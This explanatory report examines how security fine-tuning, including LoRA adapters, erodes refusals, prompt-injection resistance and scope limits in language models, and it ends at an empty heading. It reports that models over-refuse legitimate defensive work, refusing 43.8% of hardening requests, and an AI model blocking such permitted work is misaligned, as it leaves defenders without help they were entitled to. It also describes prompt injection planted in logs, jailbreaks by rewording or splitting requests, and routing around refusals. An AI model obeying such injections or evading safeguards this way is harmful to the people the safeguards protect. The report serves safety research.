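# How fine-tuning language models for security work affects refusals and other safety behaviour

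## What security fine-tuning is and which safety behaviour is at stake

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised dataset. Security teams and AI developers fine-tune models for work such as sorting reports of software flaws, analysing malicious programs and testing networks for weaknesses. The starting model has usually had safety training, so it refuses requests for things like ransomware. Some security fine-tuning deliberately relaxes these refusals because defenders handle much of the same material as attackers. Other security fine-tuning does not have this aim but still changes the weights that refusals depend on. In both cases, the worry is spillover, a rise in compliance with harmful requests outside the tasks that the team meant to permit.

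### How a model learns to answer and to refuse

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts in small steps. In the first and longest stage, pretraining, the model learns to continue text from web pages, books and code. A pretrained model may well follow a question with more questions instead of answering it, so developers train it further on conversations. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes models fine-tuned on lists of messages in which the model plays one participant, the assistant.

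Models learn to refuse through more training of the same sort. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers typically start from a detailed written policy. They then train the model on examples that people or other models derive from that policy, which pair forbidden requests with answers that decline. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which people or a second model rate answers and training makes the better-rated kind more likely. The learned tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the model's knowledge of network protocols or French grammar, not in a separate list of banned topics.

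Security fine-tuning is mostly supervised, which means that the dataset consists of prompts x, each with a desired answer y. Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity as large as possible:

Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

Here yₜ is the fragment at position t of the answer, y₍<ₜ₎ is everything before it, and P is the probability that the model gives to that fragment. Training aims to make each fragment of the desired answers more probable. The sum covers only the pairs in the dataset, so if no pair contains a request for ransomware, training neither rewards the model for continuing to refuse such requests nor penalises it for stopping. Any change in these refusals is a side effect, and experiments have found that even harmless data can weaken them.

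### What an adapter changes

Full fine-tuning updates every weight and leaves the team with a second model as large as the first. To avoid that cost, many teams train an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the model while the original weights stay frozen. The commonest kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced at Microsoft. A language model consists largely of matrices that turn one list of numbers into another. For each matrix that the team chooses to adapt, LoRA replaces W with

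W′ = W + (α/r)BA

- W is the original matrix, with d rows and k columns. Training does not touch it.
- B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. These two thin matrices hold all the weights that training changes.
- r, the rank, is a small number that the team picks in advance.
- α is a constant that sets how strongly the adapter acts. With r = 16 and α = 32, for instance, the model adds BA at double strength.

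Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the product BA is zero and the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the starting model.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of adapter weights for one matrix as the rank times the sum of the matrix's inputs and outputs. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights, and its adapter at rank 16 has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or 0.78% as many. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on some of the matrices in GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, and cut the file they had to store for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

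The team can also remove an adapter. If it keeps A and B in a separate file, it can load the starting model with or without them, or swap in an adapter for another task. It can instead merge the adapter by computing and storing W′, which makes the model slightly faster to run. Subtracting the same product from W′ restores W, but someone who receives only the merged weights doesn't have the A and B needed to compute that product. A separate adapter is convenient for safety testing because the team can give the model the same request with the adapter on and off.

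The LoRA results give no reason to expect that training only 0.78% of the weights limits the change in behaviour to a similar share. On a standard set of language-understanding tests, Hu and colleagues trained 0.3 million weights of a model called RoBERTa-base and got an average score of 87.2, against 86.4 when they trained all 125 million. On GPT-3, a rank of one or two was enough for matrices with a full rank of 12,288. A rank-16 adapter can push a layer's output along at most 16 directions, but it does so on every input to which the adapter's matrix A responds, including inputs that have nothing to do with security. If even one of those directions matters for refusal, the adapter can affect refusals.

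### The work the models are tuned for

The tasks range from assessing reported flaws to attacking systems with permission. Vulnerability triage means deciding which reported flaws are real and urgent. Malware analysts work out what a malicious program does, and detection engineers write rules that raise an alarm when a system's records contain traces of an attack. Penetration testers attack a system with its owner's permission to find vulnerabilities before malicious attackers do.

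*CyberPal.AI* (Levi, Alluouche and colleagues, 2024) describes one dataset for such training, built at IBM Research from 152,874 seed instructions that were then expanded with the help of a language model. About 46,000 of the seed instructions came from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques, and another 62,000 from BRON, a graph that links such catalogues with lists of known software flaws. The rest drew on threat reports, detection rules and questions from a security forum. Nearly all of this material is reference knowledge about attacks, of the kind a student of defence would read. The exercises include explaining a detection rule, summarising, and matching an alert to the technique behind it, and every type the paper lists calls for an answer rather than a refusal. The tuned models beat their starting models by up to 24% on average on tests close to the training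 tasks, and by up to 10% on public security benchmarks.

Security requests range from plainly defensive, such as tightening an access policy so that each employee can reach only what the job requires, to plainly harmful, such as writing ransomware to extort a company. Some requests in between are dual-use. A scan of a private codebase for common vulnerabilities, for example, could help an owner who wants to fix the code or a thief who has stolen it. Linder and colleagues vary this request to show how gradually the model's contribution to an attack can grow. A scan for syntax errors contributes nothing, and a scan for vulnerabilities contributes a little. If the user also wants a working exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw), the model does much of an attacker's technical work. If the user then wants it run against other people's systems, the model does nearly all of that work. A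 team tuning a model has to decide how much of this help to allow, and then hope that the training examples convey the same limit.

### Three safety behaviours

"Safety" in this setting covers at least three things that a model does, and they can fail separately.

A model refuses when it declines a request because of what the user asked for. A refusal can still include help, as when a model declines to write an exploit but offers detection rules instead.

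Resistance to prompt injection concerns where an instruction comes from. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that the model reads, in order to override those of its user or operator. OpenAI addresses this by ranking the sources of instructions. Its own fixed rules come first, followed by its other instructions, then the application developer's, then the user's. Web pages, quoted text and tool outputs have no authority unless a higher-ranked source grants it. Prompt injection is a pressing concern in security work because attackers wrote so much of the material the model reads. For example, an intruder might leave a line in a log telling any AI analyst to report the machine as clean. A model that is excellent at refusing harmful requests could still obey that line, because it looks nothing like a request for ransomware.

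The remaining behaviour is staying within authorised scope, which covers the systems that a worker or agent has permission to test or use and the actions they may take on them. It matters most for agents, which are models that run commands and use tools with little supervision. The same action can be legal on one machine and a crime on another, and a model cannot tell from a command's wording whether the user has permission. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which gives vetted users of the Claude models more room for security work, requires in-house red teams (staff who play the attacker) to confirm that someone with authority over the systems authorises each test in advance. In an example from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), a user asks the version for vetted defenders to try an exploit on a named live server, and the model responds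 by offering to check systems that the user's organisation owns.

A security team may well want a model to refuse fewer requests within a certain range of tasks, but it has no reason to want one that follows instructions found in malware or accesses a neighbour's network without permission. Counting refused requests, the most common measure of safety in this field, doesn't show whether a model does either of these things.

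### Refusals in the weights and filters outside them

A commercial service can refuse a request through the model itself or through a system-level filter, a separate program that blocks requests or answers without changing the model's weights. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes training models to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials, and running automated classifiers that look for signs of suspicious activity. Users can sometimes tell from the wording whether the model or the filter refused. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a working demonstration of a published flaw. With ordinary GPT-5.5, the filter may return a notice that the service has flagged the chat, or the model may decline and suggest safer help. OpenAI loosens the filter for vetted defenders, and the model writes the demonstration.

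Anthropic has published the categories that it trains its filters to recognise for one model, Claude Fable 5:

| Class of request | Examples | What the filters should do |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Fixing known flaws, log analysis, incident response, reverse engineering of malware | Allow |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly reachable systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, block a large fraction |
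| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Prohibited | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |

Anthropic accepts that the filters also block some benign requests. It requires a request to look very clearly safe to pass, and calls the range of benign requests this blocks a "safety margin". It made that margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic therefore tells customers in its *Usage Policy* that a block does not by itself mean they have broken a rule.

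An adapter acts on the weights and leaves such a filter unchanged. Harmful requests may therefore still fail in tests of a tuned model behind a filter, even though the model itself would now answer them.

### Why teams tune their own models

One reason is skill, as the *CyberPal.AI* scores suggest. Another is over-refusal, the refusal of a legitimate request that resembles a harmful one. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of it. The paper uses 2,390 requests that students made while defending live systems in a US college competition, so all of them were legitimate. Models refused 12.2% of these requests overall, but 43.8% of those about hardening systems against attack, 34.3% of those about malware analysis and none of those about log analysis. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared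 with 11.2% of the rest.

Claiming to have permission did not reduce refusals. Models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the defending team, against 11.6% of those that did not. When the researchers reworded those requests to remove the mention, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to associate such claims with trickery. These figures call for caution because they count vague, generic answers as well as outright refusals, and because the three models all date from 2024. Refusal rates ranged from 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet down to 6.6% for Meta's Llama 3.3.

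There are many complaints about 2026 models refusing security work, but few include a count of the requests the models accepted. The most substantial complaint is Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). In July an autonomous AI agent broke into the company's systems, and its staff wanted a model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. They first tried commercial models, which blocked the work because it involved submitting real attack commands. The team then ran the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Anthropic's own table classes incident response as benign. Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, so it has some interest in reporting that one worked where commercial models refused, but it added that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

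Many of the other complaints come from companies with products to sell. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) quotes the head of ExtraHop, a threat-detection firm, and describes an alliance of 15 vendors that promotes a design for switching between models when one refuses. Bianco's *The safety penalty* (2026), written for Cisco's security arm, argues that defenders need either a fallback model or one that does not refuse at all. The complaints may still be true. ExtraHop's engineers reported a concrete case in which many models would not investigate a known Windows flaw until the team described the task differently, and one model refused throughout. But a vendor whose product works around refusals has little reason to report cases where models did not refuse.

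Some complaints come from people with no such product. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for easy security improvements in their own project. It found a flaw with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer could apply for an exemption, but that required an identity document and a wait. In InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), security researchers also say that models behave inconsistently even after verification, answering a request in full one day and refusing it the next. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, says in the same article that this hurts defence because a researcher can hardly confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it.

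The developers acknowledge the friction, but they argue that defensive and offensive work often rely on the same knowledge, as OpenAI puts it, and that the wording of a request does not reveal who is asking. Believing what users say does not solve the problem. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests for identical actions with different opening remarks, and all three refused one and carried out the other, so an attacker only needs to find the right remark. An attacker can also split a job into pieces that each look innocent. Given that uncertainty, Anthropic would rather block some legitimate work than let a very capable model help with an attack that other tools could not support. Both companies now try to establish identity outside the conversation by vetting users, then loosen the safeguards for those they approve. OpenAI also offers a smaller group restricted models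 trained to refuse less. Anthropic warns approved users that they may still encounter refusals and blocks on permitted work.

Over-refusal is a reason for a team to run its own model, but not in itself a reason to fine-tune it. Hugging Face solved its problem by switching to a model it ran itself. Switching does change what fine-tuning puts at risk, because a team that runs an open-weight model no longer has the provider's filters and account checks. Unless the team builds replacements, the only refusals left are those trained into the model's weights, which fine-tuning with an adapter can alter.

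## Theory of why permitted training weakens refusals

If training an adapter on triage reports makes a model less likely to refuse requests for ransomware, some unintended effect of the training must explain the change. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) sorts the possible explanations into two groups. The first concerns the model, and includes the idea that refusal depends on a few weights or on the first few words of a reply. The second concerns the data, such as how similar the new examples are to the old safety training. Several explanations could be true of the same model, but they lead to different predictions about security data.

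### Forgetting

A neural network that learns one task and then another often gets worse at the first, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to refusals and treats safety training as the first task and the customer's data as the second. Ordinary fine-tuning minimises only L_new, the model's loss (a measure of error) on the new data. Because L_new doesn't include the safety data, an update counts as an improvement if it makes security answers slightly more probable, even if it also makes refusals far less probable.

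The missing term explains why training does not repair damage to refusals. It doesn't explain why the damage happens, since refusals might depend on few of a model's billions of weights. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calculates what would happen if updates pointed in random directions. If a safety behaviour depends on d directions out of n, a random update puts only about d/n of its squared length into them. With invented values of d = 1,000 and n = 8 billion, that is one part in 8 million, so refusals should survive.

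Real updates are not random, and Springer and colleagues describe two ways they can reach the sensitive directions. In the simpler case, the gradient (the direction in which training moves the weights) points partly along these directions from the start. The distance moved along them then grows with training time t, and the damage grows with t². In the other case, the gradient starts out almost perpendicular to them but turns toward them as the weights move. The distance then grows with t², and the damage grows at least as fast as t⁴. Doubling the training time would multiply that minimum by 16, which could look like a sudden collapse to someone observing only the model's behaviour.

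The t⁴ law holds only early in training, and only if the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues could not check this because the calculation required too much computation. They found that sensitivity was limited to a few directions in models of 1.7 and 3 billion weights. In full fine-tuning, a score for how far the weights had moved along those directions was mostly higher for datasets that did more harm. The score showed no such clear relationship for LoRA adapters.

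Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, give another reason why refusals might weaken first: models learn them from comparatively little data. They consider a model trained on a huge pretraining dataset, a much smaller safety dataset and a still smaller new one. They prove that as the new dataset grows, the model's fit to each older dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that older dataset's size. If there were 10,000 times as much pretraining data as safety data, the fit to the safety data would worsen roughly 10,000 times as fast. But the theorem concerns a model trained on all three datasets together. An adapter is trained on the new data alone, after everything else, with the original weights frozen, so the theorem is more an analogy for adapter training than a prediction about it.

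On the forgetting account, the content of security data hardly matters. A thousand malware analyses should do about as much damage as a thousand recipes if both change the weights equally. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report results that fit this in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. Training all the weights of Meta's 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on 100 ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca dataset raised its compliance with harmful requests from 6.2% to 75.4%. A LoRA adapter trained on the same 100 examples left compliance at 2.4%, but one trained on 5,000 raised it to 44.8%. For Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the adapter trained on 5,000 examples raised compliance only from 7.3% to 9.1%.

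The model can probably still recognise harm after the training, so "forgetting" is a misleading name if it suggests that this ability is lost. Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to bring compliance with harmful requests back to 0% after the 100-example training, and 50 after the 5,000-example training. A model that had to learn from scratch which requests are harmful would presumably need more.

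### Shallow alignment

If so little training can switch refusals off and on again, they may depend on something small. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued that refusals depend on the first few tokens (the fragments of text that a model predicts one at a time) of the reply. Llama 2 Chat, a 7-billion-weight model, began 96.1% of its replies to a set of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Google's Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable".

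Qi and colleagues then forced the pretrained versions of both models, which had no safety training, to begin each reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Pretraining alone teaches a model that it should usually continue a refusal once it has begun one. Safety training can therefore succeed by changing little more than the opening of a reply, and the evidence suggests that it did. When compared along the text of harmful answers, each safety-trained model differed from its pretrained version far more over the first few tokens than later on.

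An invented example shows how fragile this can be. Suppose that a model has only two possible openings, "I cannot" and "Here is". It gives each a raw score, called a logit, and turns the lead m of the refusing opening into a probability:

P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

If a refusal opening has a lead of 2 logits over a compliant opening such as "Here is", the model refuses 88% of the time. If security training shifts that lead by 3 logits, to −1, the model refuses 27% of the time. It may still represent the request as harmful, but once it has written "Here is", the most natural continuation is the answer.

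On a more blatant request, the refusing opening might lead by 6 logits. The same shift of 3 then lowers refusal only from 99.8% to 95.3%. Training that reduces the lead equally on every request will therefore appear to weaken refusals most on borderline requests, which are common in security work.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, explain why safety training might be shallow even though its examples contain whole refusals. After "I cannot help with", the pretrained model already predicts the rest fairly well, so training has little to correct in the later tokens. They prove that if the model gives the correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at that position is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a constant. In their measurements on two Llama models, however, that probability levelled off at around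 one half. With ε at one half, the bound is C, which places no useful limit on the gradient, so the measurements support only a looser version of the argument. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by arguing instead that early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive gradient from many positions at once.

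Shallowness cannot fully explain lost refusals, because the two models that Qi and colleagues tested were about equally shallow, yet one lost far more of its refusals than the other. After fine-tuning on summaries of chat conversations, Llama's compliance with harmful requests rose from 1.5% to 23.4%, while Gemma's went from 1.8% to 2.0%. After training on database queries, compliance was 15.4% for Llama and 2.8% for Gemma.

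Safety training also doesn't have to be shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares a standard method with one that presents the training in stages. The staged method suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly overall, and its advantage was nearly as large between the 20th and 100th tokens. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety before they answer, and finds that this training affects replies to harmful requests well beyond the opening. A prediction based on Llama 2 may not hold for models with this kind of safety training.

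For security data, the shallow account predicts that the form of the answers matters more than their subject. Every exercise type in IBM's CyberPal.AI dataset calls for an answer, so training on it should make a model more likely to start answering any request, whether about malware or bank fraud. Forcing replies to open with a refusal should then restore most refusals. When Guo and colleagues forced replies to begin with "I'm sorry", compliance fell from 59.6% to 2.1% in one damaged version of Llama 3.1 and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. They conclude that the model's knowledge of harm had survived. But Qi and colleagues showed that a forced refusal works just as well on pretrained models that never had safety training, so the drop in compliance is weak evidence that anything specific to safety remained. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) supports Guo and colleagues' conclusion more directly,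 though in models without this damage, by showing that internal signs of recognising harm grow clearer as a harmful answer gets longer.

### The formal trade-off between safety and capability

In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) derive bounds on the trade-off between safety and capability for two kinds of fine-tuning that try to protect safety. Forgetting and shallow alignment do not quantify this trade-off. The paper measures safety and capability each by a gap, which is the model's average loss on a dataset minus the lowest loss any model could reach. The safety gap uses the original safety data, the capability gap uses the new task, and smaller gaps are better.

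One approach limits the loss on safety examples during training. Developers often don't release their safety data, so the team uses a substitute and minimises

L_new + λ L_substitute

where λ sets how much the safety examples count. The bound on the safety gap has one part that shrinks in proportion to 1/λ, and others that grow as the substitute's requests and answers diverge from the originals. Raising λ therefore helps only up to a point if the team has chosen the wrong examples. The bound on the capability gap is

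G_new ≤ λ Σₓ q(x) · KL(S(x) ‖ N(x))

- The sum covers only requests x that can occur in both the substitute safety data and the new data.
- q(x) is the share of the substitute safety data that request x makes up.
- S(x) is the distribution of answers to x in the safety data, and N(x) is the distribution in the new data.
- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two distributions differ. It is zero when they agree.

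Suppose, for illustration, that requests for exploits make up 2% of the safety data and also occur in the security data. The response to them is always the same refusal in the safety data, but that refusal appears only 1% of the time in the security data. The divergence is then ln 100, or about 4.6, and with λ = 0.5 the capability gap can be at most 0.5 × 0.02 × 4.6 = 0.046. This limit would be ten times as high if such requests made up 20% of the safety data, and zero if the two datasets had no requests in common. With more overlap, a model could therefore lose more capability by keeping its refusals, and security data probably overlap with safety data more than most training data do.

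The other approach needs no safety data. It keeps the weights within a distance ε of the starting model, so the safety gap can grow by at most Lε, where L is the steepest rate at which the safety loss changes nearby. The bound on the capability gap falls below its starting value by ‖g‖²/2M, where g is the task's gradient at the starting model and M limits how fast that gradient changes. The guaranteed gain is therefore larger for tasks with a strong initial gradient. However, the proof relies on a step of length ‖g‖/M, which a very small ε may not allow.

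Chen and colleagues call these results fundamental limits, but they are all upper bounds on a gap. A low bound is reassuring, but a high one doesn't show that any harm occurs, so the theorems do not prove that gaining skill must reduce safety. They also offer little to a team that trains only on security data. λ is then zero, so the 1/λ term is unbounded and the first approach guarantees nothing about safety.

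A real adapter may also break the assumptions. To derive the capability bound, Chen and colleagues compare the trained model with a hybrid that gives task answers to every task request and safety answers to every other request in the safety data. This assumes that some setting of the trainable weights can do both. A rank-16 adapter may not be able to, because it changes the model in only a few directions, which can affect many kinds of request. This failure is spillover, so the theorem does not cover the case that worries security teams most. The bounds for the first approach also assume that training finds the best possible solution, whereas teams usually stop after a few passes through the data. Low rank does not enforce the distance limit either, because the product BA can have rank one and still be very large.

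The paper's experiments don't fill these gaps, because none of them measures refusals. Chen and colleagues first trained Llama 2 on Orca, a collection of general instructions with answers by GPT-4, and treated this as the safety data. They then trained rank-16 adapters on other tasks. Giving Orca more weight preserved performance on it but somewhat reduced performance on the new task. The reduction was smallest for code editing, which has little in common with Orca. Limiting the distance preserved Orca performance well but reduced performance on the new task more. These results support the idea that overlap affects how well a model retains earlier training in general, which may or may not extend to refusals.

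### Proximity and its rival

Security training data may weaken refusals more than other data because much of it rewards answering requests that closely resemble ones the model refuses. This may move the line the model draws between the two. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (Pan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) plotted models' internal representations of harmful, harmless and wrongly refused requests. The three kinds formed separate clusters, and the wrongly refused requests often lay near the border between the other two. Training a model to answer those requests may also make it more likely to answer harmful ones just across the border.

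The two-opening example makes this more exact. Suppose that training takes one small gradient step towards answering request x. The refusing opening's lead on some other request x′ then changes by about

Δm(x′) ≈ −η · P(refuse | x) · ∇m(x)·∇m(x′)

Here η is the step size, and ∇m(x) lists how strongly each weight affects the lead on x. The last product is large when the leads on the two requests depend on the same weights in the same way, so the leads on similar requests tend to move together. Because of the middle factor, an example that the model would have answered anyway barely moves the lead. The proximity account therefore implies that training on log analysis, which models in the defence competition never refused, should weaken refusals less than training on hardening systems, which they often refused. The forgetting account gives no reason to expect this difference.

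Experiments on similarity give this account only modest support. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) safety-trained copies of Llama 2 on 5,000 examples chosen to be either similar or dissimilar to Alpaca, then fine-tuned them on Alpaca. The share of harmful replies rose from 7.0% to 44.7% when the safety examples were similar and from 6.7% to 39.7% when they were dissimilar. The final rates differed by five percentage points, while both had risen by more than thirty. With 1,000 safety examples, a random selection led to more harmful replies than a similar one (56.3% against 48.3%), which the account does not predict.

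Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training data. Compliance with harmful requests still reached 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for a random 100. A second selection method gave 66.7%. Resemblance to harmful data apparently makes the damage worse but isn't necessary for it.

Security data might instead teach a model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones more precisely. If a model refuses everything containing the word "payload", examples of legitimate payload analysis might teach it a better rule. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety for Whom?* that an adapter can learn such a distinction, although they studied political persuasion. They trained one for Qwen3, an 8-billion-parameter model, using pairs of requests about the same topic, one manipulative and one harmless. On new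 pairs, refusal of the harmless requests fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusal of the manipulative ones fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%.

Those training data contained refusals, though, and most security datasets probably have few. The researchers also kept the adapted model's replies to harmless requests close to those of the starting model, which ordinary fine-tuning does not do. When they trained only on refusals of political requests, the model refused 74% of a standard set of safe prompts, up from 2%. This spillover in the opposite direction suggests that training on only refusals or only answers shifts the boundary between them, while training on both makes it more precise. Security data that contain only answers could still leave refusals of harmful requests unchanged if the starting model already separates the two kinds of request well enough, which in the formula means that the product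 of the two gradients is close to zero. Where permission is the only difference between two requests, the model can learn to separate them only if the request contains some evidence of permission.

### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

The accounts disagree about what a few controlled comparisons would show:

| Comparison | Forgetting | Shallow alignment | Proximity | Finer boundary |
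|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security data against recipes, with equal movement of the weights | Similar damage | Similar damage if the answers open alike | More damage from security data | Little damage to harmful-request refusals from security data |
| Refusals of ransomware against refusals of fraud | Both weaken | Both weaken | Ransomware refusals weaken more | Both hold, and only dual-use refusals weaken |
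| The same security answers with different openings | Little difference | Large difference | Little difference | Little difference |
| Adding refusals of fraud to the security data | Protects refusals in general | Protects refusals in general | Does little for ransomware refusals | Does little to sharpen the line within security |

Refusal rates alone could mislead in the second comparison. As the two-opening example showed, an equal push on all requests lowers refusal most where the lead was small. If a model refuses ransomware requests less firmly than fraud requests, a uniform push will lower ransomware refusals more, which could be mistaken for an effect of proximity. Researchers can avoid this by measuring the lead itself, as Guo and colleagues did by subtracting the highest logit among a list of complying first tokens from the highest among a list of refusing ones. If the lead fell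 by a similar amount for ransomware and fraud, that would count against proximity, while a much larger fall for ransomware would count in its favour.

The most direct test of whether security training gives a model a finer boundary would use pairs of requests that describe the same technical task, once with a legitimate purpose and once with a plainly harmful one. Refusal's lead over compliance should fall only for the legitimate request if training sharpens the boundary, and for both requests if training moves it. A test set of only blatantly harmful requests could miss this difference, since a lead of 6 logits can fall by half and still produce a refusal 95% of the time.

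## Experiments that train models on security data

Researchers who have trained models on security data report very different amounts of damage to safety behaviour. In the largest experiment, researchers trained seven models on nearly 55,000 descriptions of attacks, and the models' scores fell steeply on every safety test. In two smaller experiments, adapters trained on a few hundred mostly defensive examples raised the rate of harmful answers by about three percentage points. The experiments differed in their data, amount of training and definition of safety, which could explain much of the gap.

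### Training on descriptions of attacks

The large experiment is *CyberLLMInstruct*, by ElZemity, Arief and Li (2025) at the University of Kent. They built a dataset of 54,928 instructions with responses in eight stages, from sources including hacking-competition challenges, academic papers, industry reports and databases of known software flaws. Malware accounts for 35% of the pairs, and phishing and other social engineering for 25%. The rest covers attacks that overload a service or intercept its traffic (10% each), previously unknown flaws (8%), password attacks (6%), and attacks on connected devices and injection attacks (3% each).

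ElZemity and colleagues call the CyberLLMInstruct data pseudo-malicious. The responses explain step by step how to carry out malicious actions such as creating malware, sometimes with pseudo-code (an outline of a program in near-ordinary language), but they contain no working harmful code. Few security teams would fine-tune a triage assistant on such material. Safety training teaches a model to refuse many requests of this kind, and fine-tuning on CyberLLMInstruct trains it to answer them. Some loss of refusals is therefore a direct effect of the training data, and only losses on unrelated requests count as spillover.

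The training improved the models' knowledge of security. The best model scored 92.50% on CyberMetric, a multiple-choice security test. The test measures whether a model recognises correct answers, so a high score doesn't show that it can do security work.

The team measured safety using a list of ten risks in applications built on language models, published by OWASP, a software security non-profit. A testing program called DeepEval used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 275 attacks by varying each of 25 weaknesses in 11 ways, such as disguising the text or spreading a request over several turns. GPT-4o graded the replies. A score of 1 means fully secure and 0 means completely vulnerable, and each figure is an average over five runs.

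The table gives scores before and after training for three of the ten risks, with the mean of all ten in the last column. The figures come from the team's follow-up paper, *Analysing Safety Risks in LLMs Fine-Tuned with Pseudo-Malicious Cyber Security Data* (ElZemity, Arief and Li, 2025).

| Model | Prompt injection | Data and model poisoning | Excessive agency | Mean of ten risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
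| Phi 3 Mini 3.8B | 0.88 → 0.40 | 0.85 → 0.40 | 0.86 → 0.38 | 0.89 → 0.42 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.90 → 0.25 | 0.87 → 0.25 | 0.88 → 0.30 | 0.87 → 0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.87 → 0.30 | 0.89 → 0.30 | 0.90 → 0.32 | 0.89 → 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.92 → 0.35 | 0.88 → 0.32 | 0.87 → 0.40 | 0.87 → 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.95 → 0.15 | 0.93 → 0.20 | 0.92 → 0.25 | 0.93 → 0.27 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80 → 0.25 | 0.84 → 0.25 | 0.84 → 0.35 | 0.85 → 0.35 |
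| Llama 2 70B | 0.85 → 0.20 | 0.90 → 0.22 | 0.89 → 0.28 | 0.87 → 0.35 |

After fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B's prompt-injection score fell from 0.95, the best of any model, to 0.15, the worst. The smallest model, Phi 3 Mini, had the smallest drop, but size does not explain the pattern, because Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 are the same size and their scores fell by 0.57 and 0.80.

The names of the risks can be misleading. OWASP uses "prompt injection" for any input that maliciously alters a model's behaviour, including both jailbreaks, where users word their requests to get past refusals, and instructions hidden in a document or log. Under "data and model poisoning", DeepEval tested for bias, toxic language, graphic content, help with illegal activity and threats to personal safety. This column is therefore the closest of the three to an ordinary test of whether a model refuses harmful requests.

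All 70 scores, ten for each of seven models, fell by at least 0.32. This uniformity suggests that the ten risks may not be ten separate findings. "Supply chain", for example, refers to tampering with a model's training data or the platform it runs on, which can't be detected by prompting the model, so the team inferred the score from tests of other risks. A single change, such as a greater tendency to comply with prompts, could have lowered all ten scores. The trained models also took longer to finish the tests, by 17 minutes for Phi 3 Mini and 68 for Llama 2 70B, which fits this explanation. ElZemity and colleagues attribute the delay to detailed answers where the starting models had often refused immediately.

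It is less clear which versions of the seven models the team started from. The follow-up paper's references link to pretrained versions of six models, which have had no safety training, and to a version of Phi trained to hold conversations. If the team started from pretrained models, the experiment did not measure the loss of safety training, and a starting score of 0.95 would be hard to explain, because the pretrained models that Qi and colleagues tested answered most harmful requests. The quick refusals suggest that the team used safety-trained versions and linked to the wrong ones, but the paper does not confirm this.

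ElZemity and colleagues also do not say whether they trained all the weights or only adapters. They describe a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, but Llama 2 70B occupies 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and full training needs several times more. They therefore probably trained an adapter on a compressed copy of that model, unless they kept most of it outside the processor's memory. They could have used either method for the smaller models. The choice could matter a great deal, because full training did far more damage than an adapter when Guo and colleagues tried both on Llama 3.1 with the same data. The length of training is also uncertain. *CyberLLMInstruct* describes ten passes through the data and the follow-up paper describes three, yet both report that Llama 3.1's score fell from 0.95 to 0.15.

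### A second test tool

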